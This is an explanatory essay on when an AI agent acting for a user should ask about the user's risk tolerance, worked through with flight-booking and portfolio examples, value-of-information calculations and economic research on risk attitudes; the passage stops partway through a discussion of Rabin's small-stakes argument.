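# When an AI Agent Should Ask About Risk Tolerance Rather Than Assume It

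## What does it mean for an agent to assume someone's risk tolerance?

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks for a user instead of only giving advice. They book travel, place orders and move money. Much of this work involves choosing between a safer option and a riskier one, and the right choice depends partly on how the user feels about risk, commonly called risk tolerance. Economists use the term "risk attitude" for the way a person ranks options whose outcomes are uncertain.

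*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) starts with a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. Ellis and Huang worry that the agent will pick a non-refundable ticket with a dreadful layover. To add risk to their case, suppose the agent finds a non-refundable fare at $900 and a refundable one at $1,150, and there is a one-in-five chance that the traveller's meeting will move to another week. If it moves, a traveller with the non-refundable ticket has to buy a second one for another $900. A traveller with the refundable ticket gets the money back, rebooks at the same price and still pays $1,150 in total. The word "cheapest" doesn't settle which ticket to buy, because the $900 fare has the lowest listed price but may end up costing $1,800, and the traveller probably wasn't thinking about that when typing the instruction.

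### The flight in numbers

In decision theory, a gamble is any option with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. The non-refundable fare is a gamble because it has an 80% chance of costing $900 and a 20% chance of costing $1,800. A gamble's expected value is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected cost of the non-refundable fare is $1,080, which is $70 less than the refundable fare, so a traveller who cared only about the average would take the non-refundable ticket.

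Most people care about more than the average outcome. Say the traveller has $2,000 for the whole trip, and the money left after the flight pays for the hotel and meals. The refundable fare leaves $850 for certain, while the non-refundable fare leaves either $1,100 or $200, on average $920. Being down to $200 in a foreign city is bad in a way that an extra $250 doesn't make up for. To account for this, the standard theory uses a utility, a number for how good each outcome is for the person. Under the theory, people should maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If the traveller's utility is the square root of the dollars left, the non-refundable fare scores slightly higher, at 0.8 × 33.2 + 0.2 × 14.1, or about 29.4, compared with 29.2 for the refundable fare.

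This traveller is nonetheless risk-averse, meaning that she would accept a sure amount somewhat below a gamble's average instead of the gamble. The sure amount she values exactly as much as the gamble is its certainty equivalent. For her it is $862, so she would give up at most $58 of the $920 average to avoid the uncertainty. The refundable fare would cost her $70 of that average, which is slightly too much.

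Economists often sum up risk aversion in one number, the risk-aversion coefficient γ. The utility of x dollars is usually written as x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or as the logarithm of x when γ = 1. Someone with a γ of 0 considers only the average payoff, while the square-root traveller has a γ of 0.5.

| γ | Certainty equivalent of the non-refundable fare | Better fare (refundable leaves $850) | Loss from buying the other one |
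|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $920 | non-refundable | $70 |
| 0.5 | $862 | non-refundable | $12 |
| 1 | $782 | refundable | $68 |
| 2 | $579 | refundable | $271 |

The preferred fare changes just below γ = 0.6. These results depend on treating the $2,000 as the only money that matters. If the traveller with γ = 1 thinks of the extra $900 as a loss from savings of $200,000, the uncertainty costs her about 33 cents and the non-refundable fare is clearly better for her. So even an agent that knew her γ would still need to know what she measures a loss against.

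### Why one coefficient may not be enough

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices that no utility function can explain. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) illustrates one kind with a later example from psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is called the common-ratio effect because the probabilities in the second pair are those in the first divided by four.

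If the utility of nothing is set at zero, taking the sure $3,000 means that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000. Taking the 20% chance means that 0.2 times the utility of $4,000 is more than 0.25 times the utility of $3,000. Multiplying both sides by four gives a utility of $3,000 that is less than 0.8 times that of $4,000, which contradicts the first choice. Counting only the prizes, the sure $3,000 implies a γ above about 0.22, and the 20% chance implies a γ below it. An agent that fitted γ to either choice would therefore predict the other one incorrectly.

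Researchers disagree about how many people choose this way. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The effect was more common when the stakes were large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize was close to the top one. The wider set of findings behind prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, has held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports a rerun of their 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, in which 12 of 13 theoretical contrasts replicated.

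Noisy choices can produce the Allais pattern even in a person whose preferences fit expected utility theory. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, so a person who sometimes chooses by mistake will do so more often on the scaled-down pair. McGranaghan and colleagues made this argument in 2024. They asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method has biases of its own. They propose a stricter test on choices, which counts an option as preferred only if people choose it more than half the time, and then checks whether the preference reverses between the pairs. By that test, 41% of the 143 studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse.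 In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, which cover a wider range of gambles, the figures are 10% and 10%.

That effect seems real but narrow, and it is strongest in the kinds of choices experimenters have traditionally used to test for it. Ellis and Huang found at least one Allais-type pattern, in one direction or the other, in 75% of their subjects, but someone answering their six test questions by coin flip would show at least one about 94% of the time. In the same experiment, a plain expected-utility model with one coefficient per person and an allowance for error correctly predicted 75% of people's later choices, and prospect theory did about as well. An agent can therefore reasonably use one coefficient to summarize a person's risk tolerance. That summary is most doubtful when one option is certain, as the refundable fare is. A traveller who pays extra to remove the last bit of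 doubt may be quite relaxed about choosing between two uncertain itineraries.

### Why not asking is still assuming

An agent can't avoid assuming someone's risk tolerance by simply picking the best option given the odds. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates this with an example. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant, and the mediocre one is certain to seat them. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. An assistant that had only their rankings and the odds couldn't tell which of them would take the risk.

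One can object that Kate must value the restaurants differently than she states, since under the standard theory anyone with her stated utilities should gamble. Perhaps she likes the mediocre place partly because it is reliable. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this reply and prefer to keep values and risk attitudes separate. The disagreement matters little for an agent, because on either account the agent lacks information about Kate that it can't get from a restaurant guide or a probability.

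Every way of choosing implies some risk attitude. Maximising the average amounts to γ = 0, and it treats a coin flip between winning 10 and losing 1 as equal to one between winning 1,000,010 and losing 1,000,001, since both average 4.5. In the flight case, an agent that buys the non-refundable ticket acts as though the traveller's γ were below 0.6, and one that buys the refundable ticket acts as though it were above 0.6. Waiting also implies a risk attitude, because fares move. An agent's default attitude is the risk attitude it acts on when it hasn't asked, and every agent has one whether or not a designer chose it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a kind of product, the "off-the-shelf tool", for which developers deliberately set or tightly limit the risk attitude. They contrast it with a "proxy", which should copy its user's risk attitude.

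### Ask, infer or assume

An agent facing the two fares can ask the traveller, infer her attitude to risk from her past choices, or act on its default. People's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what their choices show.

In an experiment by Ellis and Huang, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then chose between 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predicted the new choices. It got 65% right with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions, and 74% with the 13 earlier choices. With only two earlier choices, it did as well as with the instructions, provided that those two came from the harder or the Allais-type questions.

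The set-up favours inference because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A booking agent has less clear evidence, since a traveller's past refundable tickets may all be from trips her employer paid for. Writing general instructions is also harder than answering a specific question about two fares. Asking and inferring overlap too, because an agent can offer a small choice and infer the person's risk tolerance from the reply. Still, the gap between 65% and 74%, which is not enormous, gives a rough sense of how much there was to learn about these people.

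### Preferences, facts and permission

Agents already ask users questions, but mostly not about risk tolerance. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when agents should check with the user, distinguishes between acting, requesting a missing fact, asking for permission, and refusing. An agent that asks "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" is requesting a fact, while one that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" is requesting permission, which it may need even when it knows every fact. People find these boundaries hard to draw too, as Pochampally's three annotators agreed more on whether an agent should go ahead than on which of the other responses fit.

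A question about risk tolerance is neither of these. For the flight, the agent might ask:

- What day do you need to arrive? (a fact)
- May I charge $1,150 to your card? (permission)
- Would you pay $250 more now to avoid a one-in-five chance of paying another $900? (a preference about risk)

The agent can't book without the arrival date and shouldn't book without permission. A missing preference is easier to overlook, because either ticket gets the traveller to Washington and she may have authorised both. Her approval of a $900 fare doesn't show that she prefers it, since she may never have learned that there was a refundable one she would have liked better. The probability that her meeting will move is separate from her preference, and she probably knows it better than the agent does. An agent that asks only about her attitude to risk will still choose badly if its one-in-five estimate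 is wrong.

### What the choice depends on

Whether the question is worth asking depends on four quantities. One is the loss from error, which is how much worse off the user is when the agent acts on the wrong risk attitude. In the table above, it ranges from $12 to $271 for the same pair of tickets. This loss is measured at the time of choice, before anyone knows whether the meeting will move. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser puts her retirement money on a wild bet that happens to pay off. She has lost nothing if a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting money, but she has lost something if she minds the risk itself. An agent must decide whether to ask before it knows the outcome, so it has to count the user's exposure to risk on either view.

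Answer reliability is how closely the user's answer matches the attitude that should guide the choice. "I'm fairly cautious" could describe a traveller on either side of 0.6. Query cost is the total burden of the question on the user, measured in the same units as the loss. It includes her time, the interruption, and perhaps a fare that sells out while the agent waits for a reply. For the traveller with γ = 0.5, who stands to lose $12, a fairly small interruption would make the question not worth asking.

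The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the user's possible attitudes. Before an answer, this is its prior. Together with the loss and the reliability, the prior determines the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to choose with an answer than without one. The agent can then weigh that value against the query cost. Surveys of choices can supply a starting point for the prior. In experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, as Clatterbuck and colleagues report them, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, with coefficients centred around 0.3 to 0.5. An agent that took those figures at face value would lean towards the non-refundable fare. But the figures come from laboratory lotteries rather than trip budgets, and travellers with coefficients above 0.6 include those with the most to lose from that ticket.

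## How is the value of a question about risk calculated?

The method for calculating the value of information is much older than AI agents. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and credits it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966). Raiffa, Schlaifer and Howard mostly considered unknown facts, such as the result of an experiment or a competitor's bid. The steps are the same when the unknown is a person's risk attitude, but it is harder to find units for adding up the values.

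Suppose an agent has to choose between two uses of a user's money. The safe option gains $60 for certain. The risky option is a coin flip between winning $600 and losing $400, which gains $100 on average. To a tolerant user with a γ of 0, the coin flip is worth $100. For a cautious user with a γ of 1, who measures the outcomes against savings of about $863, the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of minus $40, meaning she would pay up to $40 to avoid it. The agent doesn't know which kind of user it has, but it thinks there is a 20% chance that the user is cautious.

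### The calculation step by step

1. **The value of acting now.** The agent averages what each option is worth to the possible users, weighted by its belief, and picks the best option. The risky one comes to 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × (−$40) = $72. The safe one is worth $60 to everybody, so the agent would take the risk.
2. **The expected value of acting after the answer.** For each possible answer, the agent updates its belief and finds the option that would then be best. It averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. If answers are perfect, there is an 80% chance of hearing "tolerant" and taking the risky option for $100, and a 20% chance of hearing "cautious" and taking the safe one for $60. The average is $92.
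3. **The value of information.** This is the difference, $92 − $72 = $20.
4. **The decision.** The agent asks only if the value of information is more than the query cost.

In the notation of Dong and colleagues, θ is what the agent doesn't know about the user, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives each possible θ, and U(θ, a) is how good option a is for a user of type θ. If the user answers question q with y, the agent updates b to b_y, and c is the query cost.

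- Acting now: V(b) = the largest value, over all options a, of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)
- Acting after the answer: V_post(b, q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y)
- Value of information: VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)
- Ask only if VoI(q) − c > 0

If several questions pass the test, the agent asks the one with the largest surplus, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define "value of information" differently, as the value after the answer, which would be $92 here instead of $20. They then compare it with the value of acting now, so the decision is the same.

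The $20 is an average over the answers the user might give. Four times out of five the user is risk-tolerant, and the agent does what it would have done without asking. One time in five the user is cautious, and her answer saves $100 by stopping the agent from choosing an option worth minus $40 to her instead of one worth $60. The value of a perfect answer is therefore also the chance of a mistake times its cost. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask clarifying questions, uses this equivalence and calls the quantity expected regret. It proposes that people ask when even their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they would do with full knowledge.

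### How the value depends on the belief

If p is the chance that the user is cautious, the risky option is worth 100 − 140p dollars on average, which is more than $60 until p reaches 2/7, or about 29%. Below that point, the agent takes the risk, which is a mistake if the user is cautious. That mistake costs $100 and has probability p, so a perfect answer is worth 100p dollars. Above that point, the agent plays safe, which is a mistake if the user is tolerant. Denying a tolerant user the coin flip costs $40 and has probability 1 − p, so a perfect answer is worth 40(1 − p) dollars.

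| Chance p that the user is cautious | Choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Uncertainty about the user, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | risky | $5 | 0.29 |
| 20% | risky | $20 | 0.72 |
| 29% | either | $28.57 | 0.86 |
| 50% | safe | $20 | 1 |
| 80% | safe | $8 | 0.72 |
| 95% | safe | $2 | 0.29 |

The question is most valuable when the agent is indifferent between the two options. If asking costs the user the equivalent of $5, the agent should ask whenever p is between 5% and 87.5%. To skip the question, it needs to be 95% sure that a user is tolerant but only 87.5% sure that a user is cautious, because wrongly taking the risk is the costlier mistake. If asking costs $30, the agent should never ask, because the question is worth less than that even at its peak.

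The peak has a simple formula when there are two options and two possible kinds of user. If one mistake costs A and the other costs B, a perfect answer is worth at most AB / (A + B), which is always less than the smaller of the two costs. For the flight from Melbourne to Washington, suppose the traveller's γ is either 0.5 or 2. Buying her the wrong ticket costs $12 in the first case and $271 in the second, but the question is never worth more than about $11.50. The agent can avoid the $271 loss without asking by buying the refundable ticket, which at worst costs a more relaxed traveller $12. A large possible loss therefore justifies a question only if the safe choice is also expensive for some users.

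### Why reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty after the answer. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. A perfect answer removes all the uncertainty, so its information gain equals the figure in the last column of the table. The gain is highest at p = 50%, where the answer is worth only $20. The gain is the same at 20% and 80%, but the answer is worth $20 in one case and $8 in the other.

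Howard objected to using information this way in *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). He points out that in the mathematical theory of communication, losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper convey the same amount of information if they are equally probable. He argues that no theory based only on probabilities can describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise the same problem for AI assistants, where a question can score high on information gain but have no bearing on the task.

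A confidence threshold has a similar weakness. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure about the user would ask at both 20% and 80%. It would also ask if all the amounts in the example were a hundred times smaller and the answer were worth 20 cents. Dong and colleagues criticise such thresholds because designers have to retune them for each task and each cost of asking.

The flight shows how the two measures can come apart for questions on the same subject. Suppose the agent thinks the traveller's γ is equally likely to be 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. Without asking, it should buy the refundable ticket, which leaves her with $850 whatever her γ is. The non-refundable one is worth about $786 on average. Here is what three perfectly reliable questions would be worth:

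| What the agent learns | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| her exact γ | 2 bits | $20.50 |
| whether her γ is above or below 0.6 | 1 bit | $20.50 |
| whether her γ is 2 | 0.81 bits | $3.50 |

Learning the exact γ is worth no more than learning whether it is above or below 0.6, because only that affects the choice of ticket. The third question, "Are you very cautious?", splits the range of γ at the wrong point. After a "no", the agent would buy the non-refundable ticket, which is a $68 mistake if her γ is 1. So an agent should work out where its decision would change and ask about that point. The question suggested earlier, about paying $250 more for the refundable ticket, does this without mentioning γ.

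Howard's main example concerns facts instead of attitudes, but it also offers a lesson about asking several questions. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from $0 to $2 million. Without further information, the best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of $281,250. Finding out its own cost would add about $10,400. Finding out the rival bid would add $281,250, which is 27 times as much, although the range of the rival bid is only twice as wide. The company can use the rival bid to decide whether it wins, while knowing its own cost only helps it decide which contracts to avoid and how to adjust its price.

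Knowing both would add about $302,100, which is more than the sum of their separate values. The traveller's risk attitude and the chance that her meeting will move can also interact, since her attitude makes no difference if the meeting is certain to go ahead as planned. In more extreme cases than Howard's, two questions are worth asking together even though neither is worth asking alone. Under the rule in Dong and colleagues, an agent considers only the next question, so it would ask neither.

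Howard also uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on the value of any information. In the $100 example, no question about the user's attitude can be worth more than $20 when p is 20%. Real answers are worth less because they are less reliable than perfect information.

### When a question is worth nothing

An answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said. Suppose the agent asks the user with the coin flip whether he enjoys trying new restaurants. It thinks the two possible answers are equally likely, and that one would lower p from 20% to 15% while the other would raise it to 25%. The agent would learn something about the user, but it would take the risk either way because both figures are below 29%. The risky option would be worth $79 after one answer and $65 after the other, which averages to $72, the same as before the question.

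*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act without waiting for instructions, gives a related condition. A question can have positive information value only if the answer changes the agent's belief, what the user has authorised, or the value of later actions. Authorisation matters because a "yes" can allow the agent to take an option it wasn't allowed to take before, even if it already knew what the user wanted. The restaurant question shows that a change in belief isn't enough by itself. The question would also be worthless if both kinds of user preferred the same option, or if the safe option sold out while the agent waited.

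Leaving aside the drawbacks of asking, information never has negative value under the standard theory, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Some other theories of choice under risk allow exceptions.

### Why the agent can't just average utilities

So far the calculation has averaged certainty equivalents, in dollars. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2003) warns that averaging the users' expected utilities instead makes decisions sensitive to exactly how one writes each utility function down. He calls this average "expected expected utility" because the agent averages first over outcomes and then over the utility functions that the user might have.

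A utility function has no natural scale. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten, or adding a hundred to each, doesn't change how that person ranks gambles. This is harmless when there is only one utility function, but an agent that is unsure which function describes the user has to add numbers from different functions, and the result then depends on their relative scale.

In the coin flip, the agent's choice can depend on the unit it uses to count money. With the usual formulas, the tolerant user's utility is the number of dollars he has, and the cautious user's is the logarithm of that number. Taking the risky option instead of the safe one raises his expected utility by 40 and lowers hers by about 0.115. If the agent averages these changes using its probability p that the user is cautious, it will take the risk unless p is above 99.7%. If it counts money in thousands of dollars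 instead, his gain shrinks to 0.04, but her loss is still 0.115 because changing the unit shifts all her logarithms by the same amount. The agent will now play safe once p passes 26%. At p = 50%, it therefore takes the risk if it counts in dollars and refuses it if it counts in thousands, even though neither user has changed.

One possible fix is to rescale every utility function so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. In this example, the agent would then switch to the safe option at about 29%, almost the same as before. But the switching point depends on which outcomes are included. If the agent also considers a third option that could lose $800, the switching point moves to about 44%, even though neither user would ever take that option and it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two.

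### What changes when the agent measures in money

Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, recommend converting each person's expected utility into a certainty equivalent before combining them. They study a planner, such as a pension fund, that invests for many people with different risk attitudes, but note that the method also suits an automated adviser unsure of one client's risk attitude. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change a certainty equivalent, and people can reveal theirs by answering suitable questions with real money at stake. Certainty equivalents are also measured in money for every possible user, and the query cost can be expressed in money too. An agent can compare a minute of someone's time with $20 much more easily than with 0.115 units of logarithmic utility.

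The conversion treats a dollar as equally important to every possible user. Balter and Schweizer choose this deliberately, partly so that a person who claims to value money more than anyone else does not receive all of it. This makes sense for dividing resources within a group, but it is more doubtful for an agent that is unsure about one person's risk tolerance. The user might be cautious because money is tight. In that case a dollar matters more to the cautious user than to the tolerant one, and an average in dollars gives too little weight to the mistake that hurts her.

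Decisions that unfold over time add a complication. *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues, 2025) models an investor who knows her present risk aversion but expects it to change. It also converts utilities to certainty equivalents, on the grounds that utilities under different levels of risk aversion can't be compared directly. But a plan that is best by this measure today may no longer be best next year, so the paper looks for plans that the investor would have no reason to abandon later. This problem arises in managing someone's savings, though not in making a single booking.

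The agent must also decide how to weigh the possible users against each other. The calculations above used the plain average, which treats a 20% chance that the real user is one who would lose $100 as equal to a certain loss of $20. Balter and Schweizer allow other rules by applying a function v to each certainty equivalent before averaging. If v is a straight line, this gives the plain average. If v flattens out as the amounts grow, the agent gives extra weight to the users who would do worst. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues interpret this curvature as a dislike of the spread that comes from not knowing one's future preferences, which is separate from the risk aversion in γ. The agent therefore can't determine which v to use just by learning a user's γ.

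A mild curve makes little difference here. If v is the logarithm of the user's savings plus the certainty equivalent, the agent switches to the safe option at 27% instead of 29%, and a perfect answer at p = 20% is worth about $22 instead of $20. In the extreme case, only the user who would do worst counts. Balter and Schweizer point out that the most risk-averse person then always determines the choice, since that person has the lowest certainty equivalent for any gamble. The agent would choose the safe option, worth $60, for everyone without asking. If it did ask, the worst result would still be $60, for a cautious user, so under this rule the question is worth nothing, even though it could gain a tolerant user $40.

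## How much is lost by acting on the wrong risk attitude?

The flight and the coin flip had only two options, so a wrong guess about the user either led to the worse option or did no harm. Other choices are a matter of degree. An agent investing someone's savings can put any share of them into stocks, and a wrong γ will usually lead to a somewhat wrong share. The standard economic model of this choice gives a simple formula for the resulting loss.

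### The loss in a portfolio choice

Suppose a user can split her savings between a safe asset that returns r a year and stocks, which return m more on average. The volatility of stocks, σ, is the standard deviation of their yearly return. If she holds a share w of her savings in stocks, her average return is r + wm and its variance is w²σ². Her certainty-equivalent return is the average minus a penalty for the variance. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes this way of weighing average return against variance as the most popular among automated investment advisers.

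- Certainty-equivalent return: r + wm − γσ²w²/2
- Best share in stocks: w* = m / (γσ²)
- Loss from holding w instead of w*: (γσ²/2) × (w − w*)²

The best share in stocks, w*, is the one at which a little more would add as much to the penalty as to the average return. Elm Wealth (2024), an asset manager, calls it the Merton share, after the economist Robert Merton. Subtracting the certainty-equivalent return at another share, w, from the one at w* gives the loss formula.

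With a premium m of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the best share in stocks is 37.5% for a user with a γ of 4 and 75% for a user with a γ of 2. An agent that assumes a γ of 2 for the first user puts twice as much of her money in stocks as it should, which costs her 1.125% a year. Assuming a γ of 4 for the second user costs that user about 0.56% a year. These figures come from an idealised model, not from measurements of anyone's losses.

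The first error leaves the user only as well off as they would be with no stocks. The 75% portfolio earns an average of 4.5 percentage points more than the safe asset, but at a γ of 4 the penalty for its risk is also 4.5 points.

The loss grows with the square of the premium, so the results depend heavily on the premium assumed. *Saving and Investing over the Life Cycle* (Bovenberg, Koijen and colleagues, 2007) uses figures that imply a 4% premium, which would cut the two losses to 0.5% and 0.25%.

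### Why overestimating risk tolerance costs more

When the two users get each other's portfolios, both shares are wrong by 37.5 percentage points. The loss is twice as large for the user with a γ of 4 because she minds the same variance twice as much.

There is also a second asymmetry, which appears when an agent misjudges a single user in either direction. Halving γ doubles the share in stocks, while doubling γ only halves it. For a user whose γ is really 4, the model gives these losses:

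| γ the agent assumes | Share in stocks | Loss per year | On $100,000 | On $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 3.125% | $3,125 | $6.25 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.125% | $1,125 | $2.25 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.125% | $125 | $0.25 |
| 4 | 37.5% | none | none | none |
| 6 | 25% | 0.125% | $125 | $0.25 |
| 8 | 18.75% | 0.28% | $281 | $0.56 |
| no stocks at any price | 0% | 1.125% | $1,125 | $2.25 |

The most cautious agent does this user no more harm than one that assumes her γ is 2. That gives an agent some reason to lean towards caution when it hasn't asked, though the right default also depends on how common each kind of user is. The table also shows that small errors hardly matter. Mistaking a γ of 4 for 3 does a ninth as much harm as mistaking it for 2, so the agent needs only a rough estimate of γ.

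### How the loss grows with the stakes

The original pair of errors costs $1,125 and about $563 a year on $100,000, but about $2.25 and $1.13 on $200. A question that takes a minute to answer is clearly worth asking in the first case but might not be in the second.

Even $2.25 is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the $200 were all the user's money. Suppose she has another $100,000, already invested the way she likes. If the agent puts the $200 in the wrong asset, her overall share in stocks is off by only 0.2 percentage points, and she loses about 3 cents a year. When the agent controls a small part of a fixed fortune, the loss is proportional to the square of the amount it controls, so a tenth of the money means a hundredth of the loss. This is also why the uncertainty in the non-refundable fare cost the traveller only 33 cents when she measured it against savings of $200,000.

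### What raises or removes the loss

The loss from a wrong portfolio recurs every year until someone corrects it. Bovenberg and colleagues call it a fallacy that good and bad years cancel out and make the risk harmless in the long run. The average yearly return becomes more predictable over time, but the saver's wealth depends on the sum of the returns, whose variance keeps growing. The extra return and the variance both grow in proportion to time, so the best share of total wealth to hold in risky assets is the same for a long horizon as for a short one. After 20 years, the error that loses 1.125% a year has cut the certainty equivalent of the user's savings by about 20%, and the reverse error has cut the other user's by about 11%.

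Losses from small choices can also add up when the choices are repeated. An agent that makes 100 bookings using the same wrong γ makes the same kind of mistake up to 100 times, and one good answer from the user could prevent all of them. The agent may learn the user's γ along the way, which would limit the loss.

If the user can reverse a choice, the loss may be much smaller. Someone who notices after a month that her $100,000 is in the wrong portfolio has lost about $94, ignoring the cost of switching. She can't undo surgery or get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. But reversing a choice requires noticing the problem, and a portfolio that is too risky can look excellent until the market falls.

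Some choices don't depend on γ, because one option is better for everyone. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) reports that Canadian portfolios run with a financial adviser cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 points more than life-cycle funds, which automatically move savers out of stocks as they age. If two funds hold the same assets and one costs 1.5 points less, an agent can choose the cheaper one without asking, and the saving is larger than the 1.125% loss above.

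Better defaults can work the same way. In *On the Asset Allocation of a Default Pension Fund*, Dahlquist, Setty and Vestman (2018) designed a default for savers who never choose a fund, based on their age, account balance and whether they own stocks. In their model, the best default is worth 1.5% more during retirement than a common one based on age alone. In a summary titled *Only winners*, the Swedish House of Finance (2018) describes the new default as producing no losers. An agent can get this kind of improvement from account records.

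A wrong γ also does little harm when two options are nearly equally good for the user. Suppose the only available funds hold 40% and 60% in stocks. Under the loss formula, each user should get the fund closer to her best stock share, so the choice changes at a γ of 3. A user with a γ of 3.2 would lose only $80 a year on $100,000 if she were put in the 60% fund instead of the 40% fund.

### How much people differ

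An agent needs to ask about γ only if it differs much between people. It appears to do so among the roughly 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers studied by Foerster and colleagues. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most tolerant held 80%. With the premium and volatility used above, those shares would be best for people with γs of about 3.8 and 1.9, so the error in the worked example is roughly that of mistaking a client at one end of the Canadian range for a client at the other.

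Advisers also influenced these portfolios, so they are an imperfect guide to what the clients wanted. The clients' recorded characteristics, including their risk tolerance and age, explained only 12% of the variation in the share held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share by 20 percentage points. An error of that size would cost a user with a γ of 4 about $320 a year on $100,000.

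To test whether cautious clients simply choose cautious advisers, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved towards those of the new adviser's other clients. The advisers' own portfolios also strongly predicted their clients', which suggests that many advisers use their own risk attitude as a default. The study measures how little advisers tailored portfolios, but not how much worse off the clients were as a result.

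An agent can't avoid this loss by inferring someone's risk attitude from their age and income. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) cites several studies that found substantial differences in risk preferences that demographic characteristics don't explain.

### What one portfolio for everyone costs

Pension funds often use one investment strategy for many people. Dees, Nijman and Wilms (2024), in *Welfare loses of a 'one size fits all' pension contract for agents*, modelled a Dutch pension designed for someone with a γ of 5 and calculated how much other people would lose over their lifetimes. They expressed each person's loss as a percentage of the steady lifetime spending that the person would value as much as their own best plan.

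| γ of the saver | Best share of total wealth in stocks | Lifetime loss, borrowing allowed | Lifetime loss, no borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 3.3% | none (a 0.3% gain) |
| 5 | 22% | none | none |
| 10 | 11% | 8.0% | 5.5% |

The small gain is probably a numerical artefact, since by definition no plan can beat a person's own best one. These losses can't be compared directly with the yearly ones above, because they cover a lifetime and rest on different market assumptions. But they show the same asymmetry. Dees and colleagues note that Bovenberg and colleagues found it too, with a maximum loss of 6.8%. Jensen and Nielsen (2016), in *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?*, also found significant losses when two investors with different risk attitudes must share one portfolio.

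Dees and colleagues assume that a tailored plan would use the saver's exact γ, so their figures are an upper limit on the loss that asking about γ could prevent.

In the same model, other questions may matter more. For most workers, future earnings are a large part of total wealth. Someone with $100,000 in savings and $300,000 in secure future earnings who wants 20% of her total wealth in stocks should put $80,000 in them, or 80% of her savings. Dees and colleagues found that a plan that overestimates a person's future earnings can cause a loss of more than 20%. Assuming that pay is unrelated to the stock market when it isn't can cause a loss of up to 12.7%. The model has no limits on borrowing, which allows extreme positions. Still, Dees and colleagues conclude that getting earnings right seems at least as important as getting risk preferences right, although the pension industry concentrates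 on preferences. An agent that can ask only one question about a retirement account might do better to ask about the user's job than about risk tolerance.

### Rabin's argument about small stakes

The pension model uses values of γ between 3 and 10, while Holt and Laury's laboratory estimates centred around 0.3 to 0.5. With a γ of 0.4, the formula above gives a stock holding of 375% of savings, which people could reach only by borrowing. The gap arises partly because the laboratory figures treat the prizes as if they were all the money the participants had. The same choices would imply a far higher γ if they were measured against total wealth.

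In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed how serious this problem is. If someone refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, the gain would add no more to her utility than the loss would take away. Under the standard theory, a risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before. A dollar must therefore be worth at most 10/11 as much to her when she is $110 richer as when she is $100 poorer.

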